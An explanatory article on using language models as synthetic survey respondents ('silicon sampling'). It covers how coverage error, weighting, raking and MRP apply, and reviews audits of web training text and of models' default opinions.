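# Correcting population skew when language models stand in for human respondents

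## What it means for a language model to stand in for survey respondents

Silicon sampling is the use of a large language model to answer survey questions in place of people. A researcher gives the model a persona, which is a description of one person (age, sex, region, sometimes a life story), and asks it to answer as that person would. Repeating this with many personas produces a simulated survey, whose "synthetic respondents" the researcher counts as if they were people. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) coined the term and proposed the method partly to correct a known fault of language models, which learn from text written by internet users, a poor sample of most populations that social scientists study. Survey researchers have long handled poor samples by weighting, which counts some respondents as more than one person and others as less. Whether weighting also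 works on a language model is a newer question.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes one simulated survey in full. The researchers drew 1,000 adult citizens from the anonymised records of the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. One of them is a Black man aged 45 to 64 who lives in a metropolitan area of South Carolina, has at most a high school diploma and has a household income below $25,000. The census records don't include political traits, so the researchers predicted them with statistical models fitted to about 15,000 earlier interviews with real people. The models classed this man as a "very liberal" independent who did not vote in 2024 and gets his news from network or local television. The researchers then gave the language model GPT-5.4 his profile as an interview transcript, followed by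 16 questions, including whether he approves of Donald Trump's handling of the presidency. For each question, the model returned a probability for every option, for instance 65% approve, 30% disapprove and 5% don't know. The researchers did this for all 1,000 personas, weighted the results to census totals and averaged them.

The simulated survey differed from real interviews by 2.1 percentage points on Trump approval and by 12.8 on how much people had heard about a US military strike in Venezuela. The average error over the 16 questions was 6.6 points. Raising the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7. Verasight, which published the study, sells surveys of people and so has a stake in the result, but it published its prompt and the error on every question.

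Other researchers simulate each respondent in a completed human survey, so they can compare each synthetic answer with a real one. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of cultural tastes, used this method to generate 60 synthetic responses for each of 9,249 real respondents, 554,940 in all.

### Who does this, and why

Pollsters, start-ups, academics and political campaigns are all trying the method. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 members of its panel in depth, starting in autumn 2025, and is working with the AI company Simile to test simulated respondents built from those interviews. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, rule out using them for Gallup's published population estimates. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, reports on simulated focus groups for election campaigns. The main attraction is that real people have become hard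 to reach. Pew Research Center's telephone response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, according to figures that Berger, Schneier and colleagues cite in an article for Harvard's Ash Center. Morris and colleagues say that 0.5 to 2% of Americans now complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Surveying people is also expensive, while a model's answers are cheap and arrive quickly. According to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

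It is less clear how widely researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, write that synthetic populations increasingly replace human ones. But a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) found the practice relatively uncommon in survey work. In the task force's report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) see particularly serious risks to validity when synthetic answers are used for anything beyond labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory checks. AAPOR's members have since gone further with *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which defines respondents as human beings and rejects the words "poll" and "survey" for data that AI has created, so the phrase "simulated survey" is already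 contested.

Some of the opposition does not depend on accuracy. Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods at Pew, accepts in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that AI may eventually imitate real answers better, but still holds that the point of a poll is to ask people. On that view, even a perfect simulation would be the wrong tool. The weighting question is narrower and concerns only whether the estimates are accurate.

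### Why a model has an implicit population

A language model starts out as a base model, which developers have trained only to continue text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Argyle and colleagues give the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is unlikely, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web.

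A persona works by the same mechanism. In one of their tests, the text began with a first-person description of a young, white, upper-class man who was a strong Republican, and stopped just before he listed four words to describe supporters of the Democratic Party. The model GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". For a strong Democrat describing Republicans, the list began with "Ignorant" and "Racist". In both cases, the model produced words that its training made probable after such an opening, not answers from a real respondent.

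Without a persona, the model still gives an answer, and that answer blends many groups of writers. In symbols, with g standing for a group,

P(yes) = Σ P(g) × P(yes | g), summed over all groups.

P(g) is the group's share in the blend, and P(yes | g) is the chance of a yes from text that sounds like that group. The shares P(g) make up the model's implicit population, which is shorthand for the mix of groups left by the training text. Argyle and colleagues proposed replacing these shares with those of a nationally representative survey by drawing the personas from its respondents. They stated that this works only if the model gets P(yes | g) right.

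The mix of opinions in online text can differ greatly from the mix in the population, even if everybody writes something. Suppose a tenth of a country's people write nine tenths of its online text, and 80% of these heavy writers favour some proposal while 50% of everyone else does. Support is then 53% among the people but 77% in the text, counted by volume.

Most of the models that people now use are post-trained, meaning that developers have trained a base model further, on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. A post-trained model's answers to opinion questions reflect the preferences of the people who wrote the examples and gave the ratings, as well as whatever the model learned from web writers, so its implicit population is harder to trace to any body of text. A simulated survey that collects one answer per persona also needs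 each answer to be a random draw, so that a group split 60 to 40 produces both answers in about those proportions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that single answers from post-trained models are not such draws, even where the model can state the proportions when asked. Verasight partly avoids this problem by asking for probabilities instead of a single choice.

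### Coverage error

Survey researchers have a name for the harm that follows when part of the target population, the people a study wants to describe, could never have entered the data. They call it coverage error, and its size follows from simple arithmetic. The true average is the average of covered and uncovered people, each in proportion to their numbers. Subtract it from the average of the covered people alone, and what remains is

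coverage error = share not covered × (average of the covered − average of the uncovered).

Suppose 25% of adults are uncovered, and 60% of covered adults and 40% of uncovered adults would answer yes. A survey of covered adults would give 60%, but the true figure is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55%. The error is five points, which matches the formula's 0.25 × (60 − 40). It would be zero if nobody were left out, or if those left out would say yes at the same rate as everyone else. Sample size is not in the formula, so a million more interviews with covered adults would leave the estimate at 60%. Likewise, training a model on more text by the same kinds of writers would not remove the error.

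People who are covered by a survey but don't answer it bias the result by the same formula, with "did not respond" in place of "not covered". Even good human surveys look vulnerable to this bias. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by random selection, but its *Methodology* (2026) for a June 2026 wave gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, counting refusals at recruitment and later dropouts. With 97% missing, the unweighted result would be off by nearly the whole of any difference between those who answer and those who don't.

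Pollsters therefore rely on statistical adjustment, which blurs the contrast between real and simulated surveys. Recht (2026), a sceptic of silicon sampling, remarks in *Frontiers in Making up People* that pollsters already correct their samples with predictive models and could probably forecast elections from those models alone. Recht adds that this would be a good forecast but not a measurement. Even after adjustment, a poll of 1,000 people draws on 1,000 new observations of what people think, while a simulated survey contains none.

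### Weights, raking and MRP

The simplest adjustment divides the population into cells, groups defined by a combination of traits, and gives every respondent in a cell the same weight:

weight = cell's share of the population ÷ cell's share of the sample.

This is called poststratification. The invented example below crosses two age groups with two levels of education. Its sample, like much of the web, has too many young people and too many graduates.

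| Cell | Population share | Sample share | Weight | Answer yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 80% |
| Under 50, no degree | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 50 and over, degree | 10% | 20% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 50 and over, no degree | 40% | 20% | 2.00 | 40% |

Without weights, the sample gives 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 57% yes. With weights, each cell counts at its population share and the estimate becomes 16 + 15 + 5 + 16 = 52%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it depends heavily on the few older people without degrees. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, 1,000 weighted interviews give about as much precision as 780 equally weighted ones.

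Poststratification needs the population share of every cell, but official statistics often give only the totals for each trait. Raking needs only those totals. In the example, half the population is under 50 and 30% have degrees. Raking first scales the two younger cells down from 60% to 50% of the sample and the two older cells up from 40% to 50%, which leaves 25% in each of the four. It then scales the graduates down from 50% to 30% and the others up from 50% to 70%. The cells now hold 15, 35, 15 and 35%, and both sets of totals are right. Usually the second step throws off the totals set by the first, so one repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. The raked estimate is 51%, compared with 52% from full poststratification, because the totals don't include how age and education are related in the population, and raking left the two unrelated, as they were in the sample.

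Dividing a population by even a few traits produces many cells. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) divides South Korean adults by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, which makes 204 cells. A poll of 1,000 would put about five people in each on average, and an empty cell cannot be weighted up. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) deals with this by using a statistical model to estimate opinion in every cell before weighting. The estimate for women in their thirties in Seoul draws on the few such women in the poll, as well as other women, other people in their thirties and other Seoul residents. The fewer women the poll has in that cell, the more the estimate relies on the other groups. MRP then weights the cell estimates by census counts to produce a national figure.

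All three methods assume that, within each cell, the people reached resemble the people missed. Suppose the sample in the table came from the internet, half of the older people without degrees are never online, and only 20% of those offline would answer yes, against 40% of those in the sample. The true figure is then 30% for the cell and 48% for the nation. Weighting has moved the national estimate from 57% to 52%, but the data give no sign of the remaining four-point error. Finer cells help only if the traits that define them are closely related to the answer. Song and Hong cite a 2014 simulation study of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the systematic bias.

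The assumption is stricter for synthetic respondents. Because no one in a cell has been surveyed, the model's answers for that cell have to match those its real members would give. Weights can correct composition error, which comes from representing the wrong mix of people, but they cannot correct within-group error, where the model gives a group answers that its members do not give.

### Auditing a skew and repairing it

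The same arithmetic can support an audit or a repair. An audit measures how far, and in which direction, a dataset or model departs from the target population. Song and Hong audited a million Korean personas released by the chip maker NVIDIA and found that no group built from their 204 cells differed in share from the April 2026 resident register by more than 1.81 percentage points. People aged 70 and over were the most under-represented age group. A repair changes the numbers. Raking cut the largest discrepancy from 1.81 points to 0.73, and cell weights removed it altogether, by construction. Neither the audit nor the repair used any survey answers, and Song and Hong state explicitly that getting the demographics right does not make the responses valid.

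An audit requires less than a repair. To audit a model's opinions, a researcher needs a trustworthy human survey on the same questions, and the comparison is informative even if the cause of the gap remains unknown. A repair is useful mainly for questions that nobody has put to people, so the within-cell assumption has to hold without a survey to check it against. The evidence therefore has to show whether, once the mix of personas matches the population, a model's answers within each group are close enough to those of real people for the weighted average to be right.

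## What weighting can and cannot correct in theory

Argyle and colleagues set out their proposal as an equation. Let V be a person's vote and B a persona, which they call a backstory. A language model such as GPT-3 then holds, in effect, a joint distribution of the two:

P(V, B) = P(V | B) × P(B).

P(B) is the distribution of backstories in the model's implicit population, and P(V | B) is the chance that someone with a given backstory votes a given way. Argyle and colleagues replaced P(B) with backstories from respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a major academic survey of US public opinion, and used GPT-3 only to estimate P(V | B).

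The result is only as accurate as P(V | B), so they ask researchers to first check the model on the topic and groups being studied.

Their own check covered the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They gave each synthetic respondent up to ten traits from a real one, including race, sex, age, churchgoing, ideology and party. The prompt ended with a phrase like "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name. The table compares the results with the votes the real respondents reported.

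| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican share, ANES respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Correlation, everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same vote, everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Correlation, pure independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Same vote, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The match is close overall, including in 2020, after GPT-3's training text ends. It fails for independents who lean towards neither party. In 2020, GPT-3 predicted the vote correctly for 53% of them, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues treat this as the one exception and note that political scientists also expect such voters to be hard to predict.

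The exception may matter more than that. The backstories included party, which predicted the vote better than ideology when the researchers varied the traits. Among strong partisans, GPT-3 was right 97% of the time in all three years, but a rule that all partisans vote for their own party would probably do about as well. The high overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to GPT-3's accuracy on questions that party doesn't settle.

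The test also had no composition error to correct, because each synthetic respondent copied a real one and both samples therefore had the same mix of people. Apart from chance, the gaps in the Republican share come from P(V | B): GPT-3's share was 1.3 points too low in 2012, 4.5 too low in 2016 and 6 too high in 2020. The year 2020 had both the widest gap and the highest correlation. This is possible because a general tilt towards one candidate shifts the average but doesn't affect the tetrachoric correlation used here, which is designed for two-way choices.

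The same team has since become more cautious. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's success on one task doesn't carry over even to a similar one, and recommend validation in every social science study that uses a language model.

### Composition error and within-group error

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) separates the effect of a wrong mix of people from the effect of wrong answers. Its intended readers are companies that simulate their customers, but the algebra applies to any simulated survey.

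Take an invented population, half of it in group A and half in group B. A proposal has the support of 70% of A and 30% of B, so true support is 50%. The model's implicit population is 80% A and 20% B. Now combine the model's mix with the true answers: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62%. Between the truth (50) and this hybrid (62), only the mix of people differs. Between the hybrid and the model's actual estimate, only the answers differ. The total error is therefore the sum of two parts:

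composition error = Σ (model's share − true share) × true answer

within-group error = Σ model's share × (model's answer − true answer)

Both sums run over all groups. The literature calls the two problems covariate shift and concept shift. Using a finite number of synthetic answers also adds sampling noise, which shrinks as the number grows. Extra personas can reduce only this noise, which would explain why the Verasight study gained so little from using ten times as many.

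Weighting puts the true shares in place of the model's. Composition error disappears, and what remains is

error after weighting = Σ true share × (model's answer − true answer).

The next table applies this to three models that share the 80/20 mix and differ only in their group answers.

| Model's answers for A and B | Unweighted estimate | Composition error | Within-group error | Weighted estimate | Error after weighting |
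|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 (correct) | 62 | +12 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 and 45 (too high) | 69 | +12 | +7 | 60 | +10 |
| 60 and 10 (too low) | 50 | +12 | −12 | 35 | −15 |

Weighting does everything Argyle and colleagues hoped for if the model's answers for each group are correct. If the answers are instead 75 and 45, weighting reduces the error from 19 points to 10. The remaining error is larger than the within-group error of 7 points because the model is least accurate on group B, and weighting makes B count for more.

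The model that answers 60 and 10 gets the national figure exactly right before weighting because two errors happen to cancel. Its implicit population has too many supporters, and its group answers are too low. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods, points out that errors can cancel this way in any population average.

 

Weighting then removes the composition error, which had been hiding the other error, so the estimate falls to 35. A researcher who looked only at the national figure would conclude that the model was good and that weighting had made its estimate worse.

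In this example, weighting lowers the estimate by 0.3 times the gap between the model's answers for A and B. The true gap is 40 points, so the estimate should fall by 12 points. Weighting lowers it by only 9 points if the model understates the gap (75 for A and 45 for B), and by 15 if the model exaggerates it (60 and 10). Weighting cannot correct an error common to both groups. If the model answered 80 and 40, the gap would be right, but weighting would lower the estimate from 72 to 60, still 10 points too high.

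If the national figure improves after weighting, that is therefore weak evidence that the group answers are right, and if it gets worse, that is weak evidence against weighting. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to compare the model's answers with human answers group by group.

The split depends on a convention, because one could multiply the difference in shares by the model's answers instead of the true ones. The lucky model's errors would then be +15 and −15 instead of +12 and −12. This version is more useful for deciding whether to weight, since it separates the error that weighting removes from the error it leaves. Tigre and Souto adapted their method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), in which Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky call a similar choice somewhat arbitrary. A claim that composition causes, say, 60% of a model's error therefore means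 little without the formula used to calculate it.

### Overlap

A group's weight is its true share divided by its share in the source, so every group in the target population must also appear in the source. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity. If the model's implicit population consisted entirely of group A, correct answers would give an estimate of 70%, and no weight could add the missing half of the target population.

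Weighting also loses precision when a group is present but rare in the source. With the 80/20 mix, 1,000 synthetic answers have an effective sample size of 640 after weighting. If B made up only 1% of the source, each answer from B would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. Tigre and Souto measure overlap by dividing the effective sample size by the number of profiles. To get the weights, they train a classifier to tell synthetic profiles from those of real customers and convert its probabilities. They consider the overlap adequate if the ratio is above 10% and advise against using the simulated panel if it is below 1%. These cut-offs are working defaults, and the ratio can mislead when the two populations barely overlap, so they also check how easily the classifier tells the profiles apart.

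Silicon sampling lets a researcher write a persona for any group and get answers, but it doesn't fill gaps in the training text. If almost nobody in group B writes online, the answers for B have to come from what other people write about B, or from writers who only partly resemble people in B. The missing coverage becomes error within group B, so the researcher sees no extreme weight as a warning.

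Cai and colleagues distinguish these situations by comparing outcomes only across the kinds of people common to both populations, and by counting lost performance on rare or unseen kinds separately. In one example, they used data from West Virginia to train a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia, reweighting the training data may help. If similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, or if Maryland has kinds of people who hardly appear in the West Virginia data, researchers may have to collect new data.

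Survey researchers face the same conditions with volunteer samples. *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys* (Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) draws on causal research, where scientists often work without random assignment. Mercer's talk *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (2017) listed three requirements for avoiding selection bias. The sample must have the population's mix of people, it must not lack any kind of person whose answers are distinctive, and the researcher must have measured every trait that affects both who takes part and what they answer. Weighting can meet only the first. Mercer noted that in one comparison of 17 online samples, weighting had increased the error in 12, so some surveys of real people resemble the lucky model above.

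Mercer's main example of success is a 2012 election survey of Xbox users, 93% of them male and only 1% aged 65 or over. After adjustment by MRP, the survey came closer to the national vote than the average of published polls did. Even that 1% of the 345,000 respondents amounted to about 3,400 people, so overlap held. The researchers also knew each respondent's party and took the parties' shares among voters from a 2008 exit poll. Mercer concluded that demographic traits alone are probably not enough. The ANES backstories also included party, which gave GPT-3 a similar advantage.

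### Meng's identity and larger corpora

One might hope that a large enough body of text would make weighting unnecessary. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact identity for the error of an average taken from any sample, random or not:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the data include that person. To derive the identity, let R be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance of R and the answers, divided by f. This covariance is ρ times σ times the standard deviation of R, which is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the identity.

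In a large sample, even a small ρ can make the error far exceed the usual margin of error. Meng estimated from a 2016 election survey that ρ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had stated a preference under those conditions. The error would be 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 points, but the usual formula would give a margin of error of only 0.06 points. A simple random sample of 400 people would typically have the same 2.5-point error.

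The identity's f depends on the number of people, not words, so more text by the same writers changes none of the three terms. Text by people who had written nothing before can reduce the error. Meng extends the identity to weighted averages by multiplying R by each person's weight and replacing the middle term with √((1 − f + CV²) / f), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

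The volume of text each person writes acts as a weight that nobody chose. In the earlier example, a tenth of the people write nine tenths of the text, and 80% of them favour a proposal, compared with 50% of everyone else. Everyone writes, so f is 1 and an average that counts each person equally would have no error. When people are weighted by volume, however, CV is 2.67, ρ is 0.18 and σ is 0.50. Their product is 0.24, which is the 24-point gap between the actual support of 53% and the volume-weighted estimate of 77%.

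In the same formula, deliberately chosen weights raise CV if they are uneven, so they reduce the error only if they lower ρ by more than enough to offset this. Meng considers it unrealistic to expect weighting to lower ρ to the level of a random sample when the population is large and the reasons for taking part are poorly understood.

The analogy with language models is limited, because a model does not average its training text. Meng's identity covers averages of recorded answers and assumes that those answers are truthful. Extending it to other kinds of estimate is, in Meng's words, "currently an open problem". Most web text, including arguments, jokes, news reports and fiction, isn't survey answers, and how it affects a model's output depends on the prompt. A model could therefore be more accurate than the average of its text. People who never post still appear in what others write, and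 the web includes published polls, so a model might give a group's opinion correctly without any text by its members. The model could also be less accurate than the average if what others write about the group is a caricature.

Post-training also changes a model's output in ways unrelated to who wrote the training text. Argyle and colleagues noted in 2025 that post-trained models tend to vary less in their output, and that the helpful assistant persona can distort the form or tone of an answer. The identity therefore can't be used to predict the size or direction of a language model's error, but it does mean that a larger corpus can't be presumed to be more representative.

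Meng also points out that nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has an R of 1. Meng could estimate it for 2016 only because the election supplied the true result. A model's answers likewise contain no direct evidence of how far they are from the public's.

### What theory leaves to measurement

The decomposition gives the form of each error but not its size. Researchers can compare the mix of personas with a census, as in the Korean audit. A model without personas has no such list to compare, so researchers have to infer its implicit population from its training text or its answers.

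Within-group error is harder to measure. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a model's success on earlier questions cannot replace human answers to a new one, because it does not rule out systematic bias. They cite an attempt to replicate 156 published studies with language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that had not been significant in people.

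*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proposes using a random sample of people to estimate the gap between predicted and real answers. Tigre and Souto also offer a correction based on human answers. They argue that checks without human data can justify rejecting a simulated panel but never trusting one.

The size of the errors may also differ by group and by question. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' answers with US answers to the World Values Survey, over more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Adding personas brought no clear overall improvement, often made the match worse, and could shift error from some subgroups to others.

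## Audits of web text and of models' default opinions

A person's views reach a model's training text directly only if that person is online, writes something and publishes it where a web crawler can copy it, and the developer's filters keep the page. Each step can change the mix of people represented, and post-training can then change the model's answers. Researchers know much more about some of these steps than about others.

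### Who is online and who writes

The UN's telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and that 2 billion do not. The widest gap is between rich and poor countries, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Worldwide, 82% of urban and 63% of rural residents are online, as are 86% of people aged 15 to 24 and 74% of everyone else. The difference between men (79%) and women (74%) is smaller.

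These figures can be used to calculate coverage error. Suppose people online and offline differ by 20 points on some question. Leaving out those offline would bias the average by 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 points in high-income countries and by 0.68 × 20 = 13.6 points in low-income ones. Lack of access is therefore unlikely to explain a large error in a model's estimate of American opinion, but it could explain one for a poor country.

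ITU's count of internet users includes people who only read, and it is much harder to establish who writes. Most language models learn largely from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages. The archive leaves out pages that require a login and so misses a lot of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. People who post only in closed groups are therefore missing from it, as are people who are offline. Its most frequent sites include Blogspot and Wikipedia, but also eBay and the European Union's website, so much of the text comes from businesses and institutions.

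A web page rarely records its author's age, education or politics, so researchers can't compare a web corpus with a census the way Song and Hong did with the Korean personas. Some pages don't have a human author. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), AI-generated or AI-edited text was more common on English-only pages in Common Crawl than on bilingual ones, by 2.2 percentage points in February 2023 and 12.7 points in August 2026. If these estimates are right, at least 12.7% of the English-only pages contained such text in August 2026. A model trained on these pages learns partly from the output of earlier models, including any skew in it.

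### Languages and regions

A web page's language is easier to measure than its authorship. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below divides the speaker share by the page share to get the weight each page would need for languages to count in proportion to their speakers.

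| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 0.44 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 0.48 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 0.28 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 0.27 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 2.6 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 1.5 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 5.9 |

English has by far the most pages, but German and Japanese are further above their share of speakers. To match each language's share of speakers, an Arabic page would have to count about 13 times as much as an English one.

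Estimates of how much of the web is in English depend on what is counted. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that in July 2026 English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in a Common Crawl snapshot and of 49.6% of websites in a separate survey. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, allowed for sites that publish in several languages and found that only 22% of pages on a million of the most visited sites were in English (*MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES*, 2026). OBDILCI's figure may describe the web better, but a developer who trains on Common Crawl gets the crawl's proportions. None of these figures counts words, which would be closer to what a model learns from.

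A text's language is also weak evidence of which English speakers or which Arabic speakers wrote it. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open training corpora. They used clues in the web address, such as a country's domain or a language code. They could assign a region to only 25.6% of the documents, and the regions' totals differed by a factor of more than 100.

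The largest combination of language and region was British English, with 1.33 billion documents. American English probably ranks lower only because so many American sites end in .com, which doesn't identify a country. Common Crawl's own statistics have the same problem. In 2026, European domains account for 29.7% of its pages, Asian domains for 8.9%, North American domains for 1.6% and African domains for 0.6%. Another 45% are on .com and .net addresses that can't be assigned to a region.

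Al Ghussin and colleagues compared samples of their labels with two other clues. Even among the labels they were most confident in, only 22% matched the server's country and 41% matched the page's declared locale. They warn against treating any label as the author's location.

Their counts are more useful for judging the overlap that weighting requires. They divided the documents into 266 combinations of world region and cultural topic and found at least 50 documents for each, so no region is missing altogether at this coarse level. An earlier version of the audit found nothing for the Caribbean, but only because it used about a fiftieth of the English text. Coverage looks worse in finer divisions, such as Chichewa as written in Malawi, which has 546 documents. In a third of the nearly 6,000 language-region combinations whose topics they analysed, more than half of the documents came from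 a single web domain. Thousands of pages from one publisher may represent very few people, much as 1,000 interviews can have a small effective sample size.

### What filters remove

Developers rarely train on a raw crawl. They remove duplicates and spam and try to keep high-quality text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists 16 filters for this purpose. Some score a page by its similarity to sources the developer designated as good. One keeps text that a small model trained on Wikipedia can predict easily. Newer filters use a language model to rate the page. All of them favour people whose writing resembles the chosen standard.

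Cruder filters use lists of banned websites and keywords. Developers used such lists to build C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes C4 as heavily skewed towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. A multilingual version, mC4, covers 101 languages, but many are under-represented, and the text in the smaller ones is much noisier than the English text.

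*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) sorted the people named in web documents into Western and post-colonial men and women, then measured how much text about each group was removed by filters for harmful text. Text about women was affected most under both word-list and classifier filters, and in four cases out of five Western women were the worst affected. The amounts were often tiny, as every classifier removed less than 1% of sentences. The people mentioned in a text may also be quite different from those who wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of seven filters and guardrails, also relies on mentions, looking up each named person's gender and country of birth in Wikidata. Such audits are relevant to what a model learns about a group, but they can't measure how much of the group's own writing the filters remove.

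### Inferring the source from the model

Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, worked backwards from finished models. If a model finds English tweets from one place easier to predict than English tweets from another, its training text probably contained more writing like the first. They measured this with perplexity:

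perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it).

A token is a word or word fragment. A model that gives each token in a text a one-in-20 chance of coming next has a perplexity of 20 on that text. Lower perplexity means the model fits the text better.

Dunn and colleagues controlled for topic, since people in one place might tweet about football and people in another about politics. They chose 250 common words, such as "people", "school" and "money", and built small collections, or subcorpora, of English tweets posted within 25 km of 927 airports. Each subcorpus has exactly one tweet for each of the 250 words and about 3,900 words in total. They calculated the perplexity of all 86,186 subcorpora, which came from 130 countries, for six base models: three sizes of Facebook's OPT, which is trained only on English, and three of the multilingual BLOOM. In the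 table, zero is a model's average over all subcorpora, and one unit is a standard deviation.

| Country | OPT (2.7 billion parameters) | BLOOM (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Canada | −0.79 | −0.86 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | +0.22 | +0.06 |
| India | +1.06 | +1.13 |
| Philippines | +1.01 | +1.52 |
| Malaysia | +1.38 | +1.16 |

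OPT and BLOOM both fit American English best and South and Southeast Asian English worst. Larger models had almost the same pattern as smaller ones. Although OPT and BLOOM were trained on different texts, their scores correlated at nearly 0.9, except for those of the smallest BLOOM model. The pattern was also stable over time. Of the 153 places with enough tweets to compare two periods, the fit changed significantly in only five for OPT and four for BLOOM.

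Perplexity is only indirect evidence of where a model's training data came from, because neither family of models comes with a record of where its text was written. Dunn and colleagues note that a poor fit could reflect unfamiliar grammar or just unfamiliar place names. The agreement between OPT and BLOOM doesn't resolve this, since both were tested on the same tweets. If tweets from Manila contain more words from other languages than tweets from Ohio do, almost any model trained mainly on standard English would predict them less accurately. The people who tweet in English near an airport are also a select group, especially in countries where few people speak English at home. Even a model that predicts a group's wording well could be wrong about its opinions.

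Dunn and colleagues could not explain the pattern, which is the most discouraging result for weighting because weights need measured traits that account for the skew. Among the obvious candidates, a country's population and income per person had no clear relation to its fit, and a city's volume of international air travel had no clear relation to the city's fit. Fit also varied widely between cities in India and Indonesia, but hardly at all between those in the United Kingdom.

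### Default opinions in earlier models

A more direct test for opinion research is to ask a model survey questions without naming any group, then compare its default answers with the public's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a dataset they called OpinionQA. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete.

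For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter, set aside the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They then compared this distribution with the answers of Pew's respondents:

score = 1 − W / (N − 1).

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance. For answers on a scale, W is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move to match the public's. A model's representativeness is its average score over all questions, where 1 would be a perfect match.

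Suppose 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not too much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is 0.8 steps away on average and scores 0.73. A model that gives every option 25% is 0.5 steps away and scores 0.83. The score therefore favors spread-out answers, even when they contain no information about the public.

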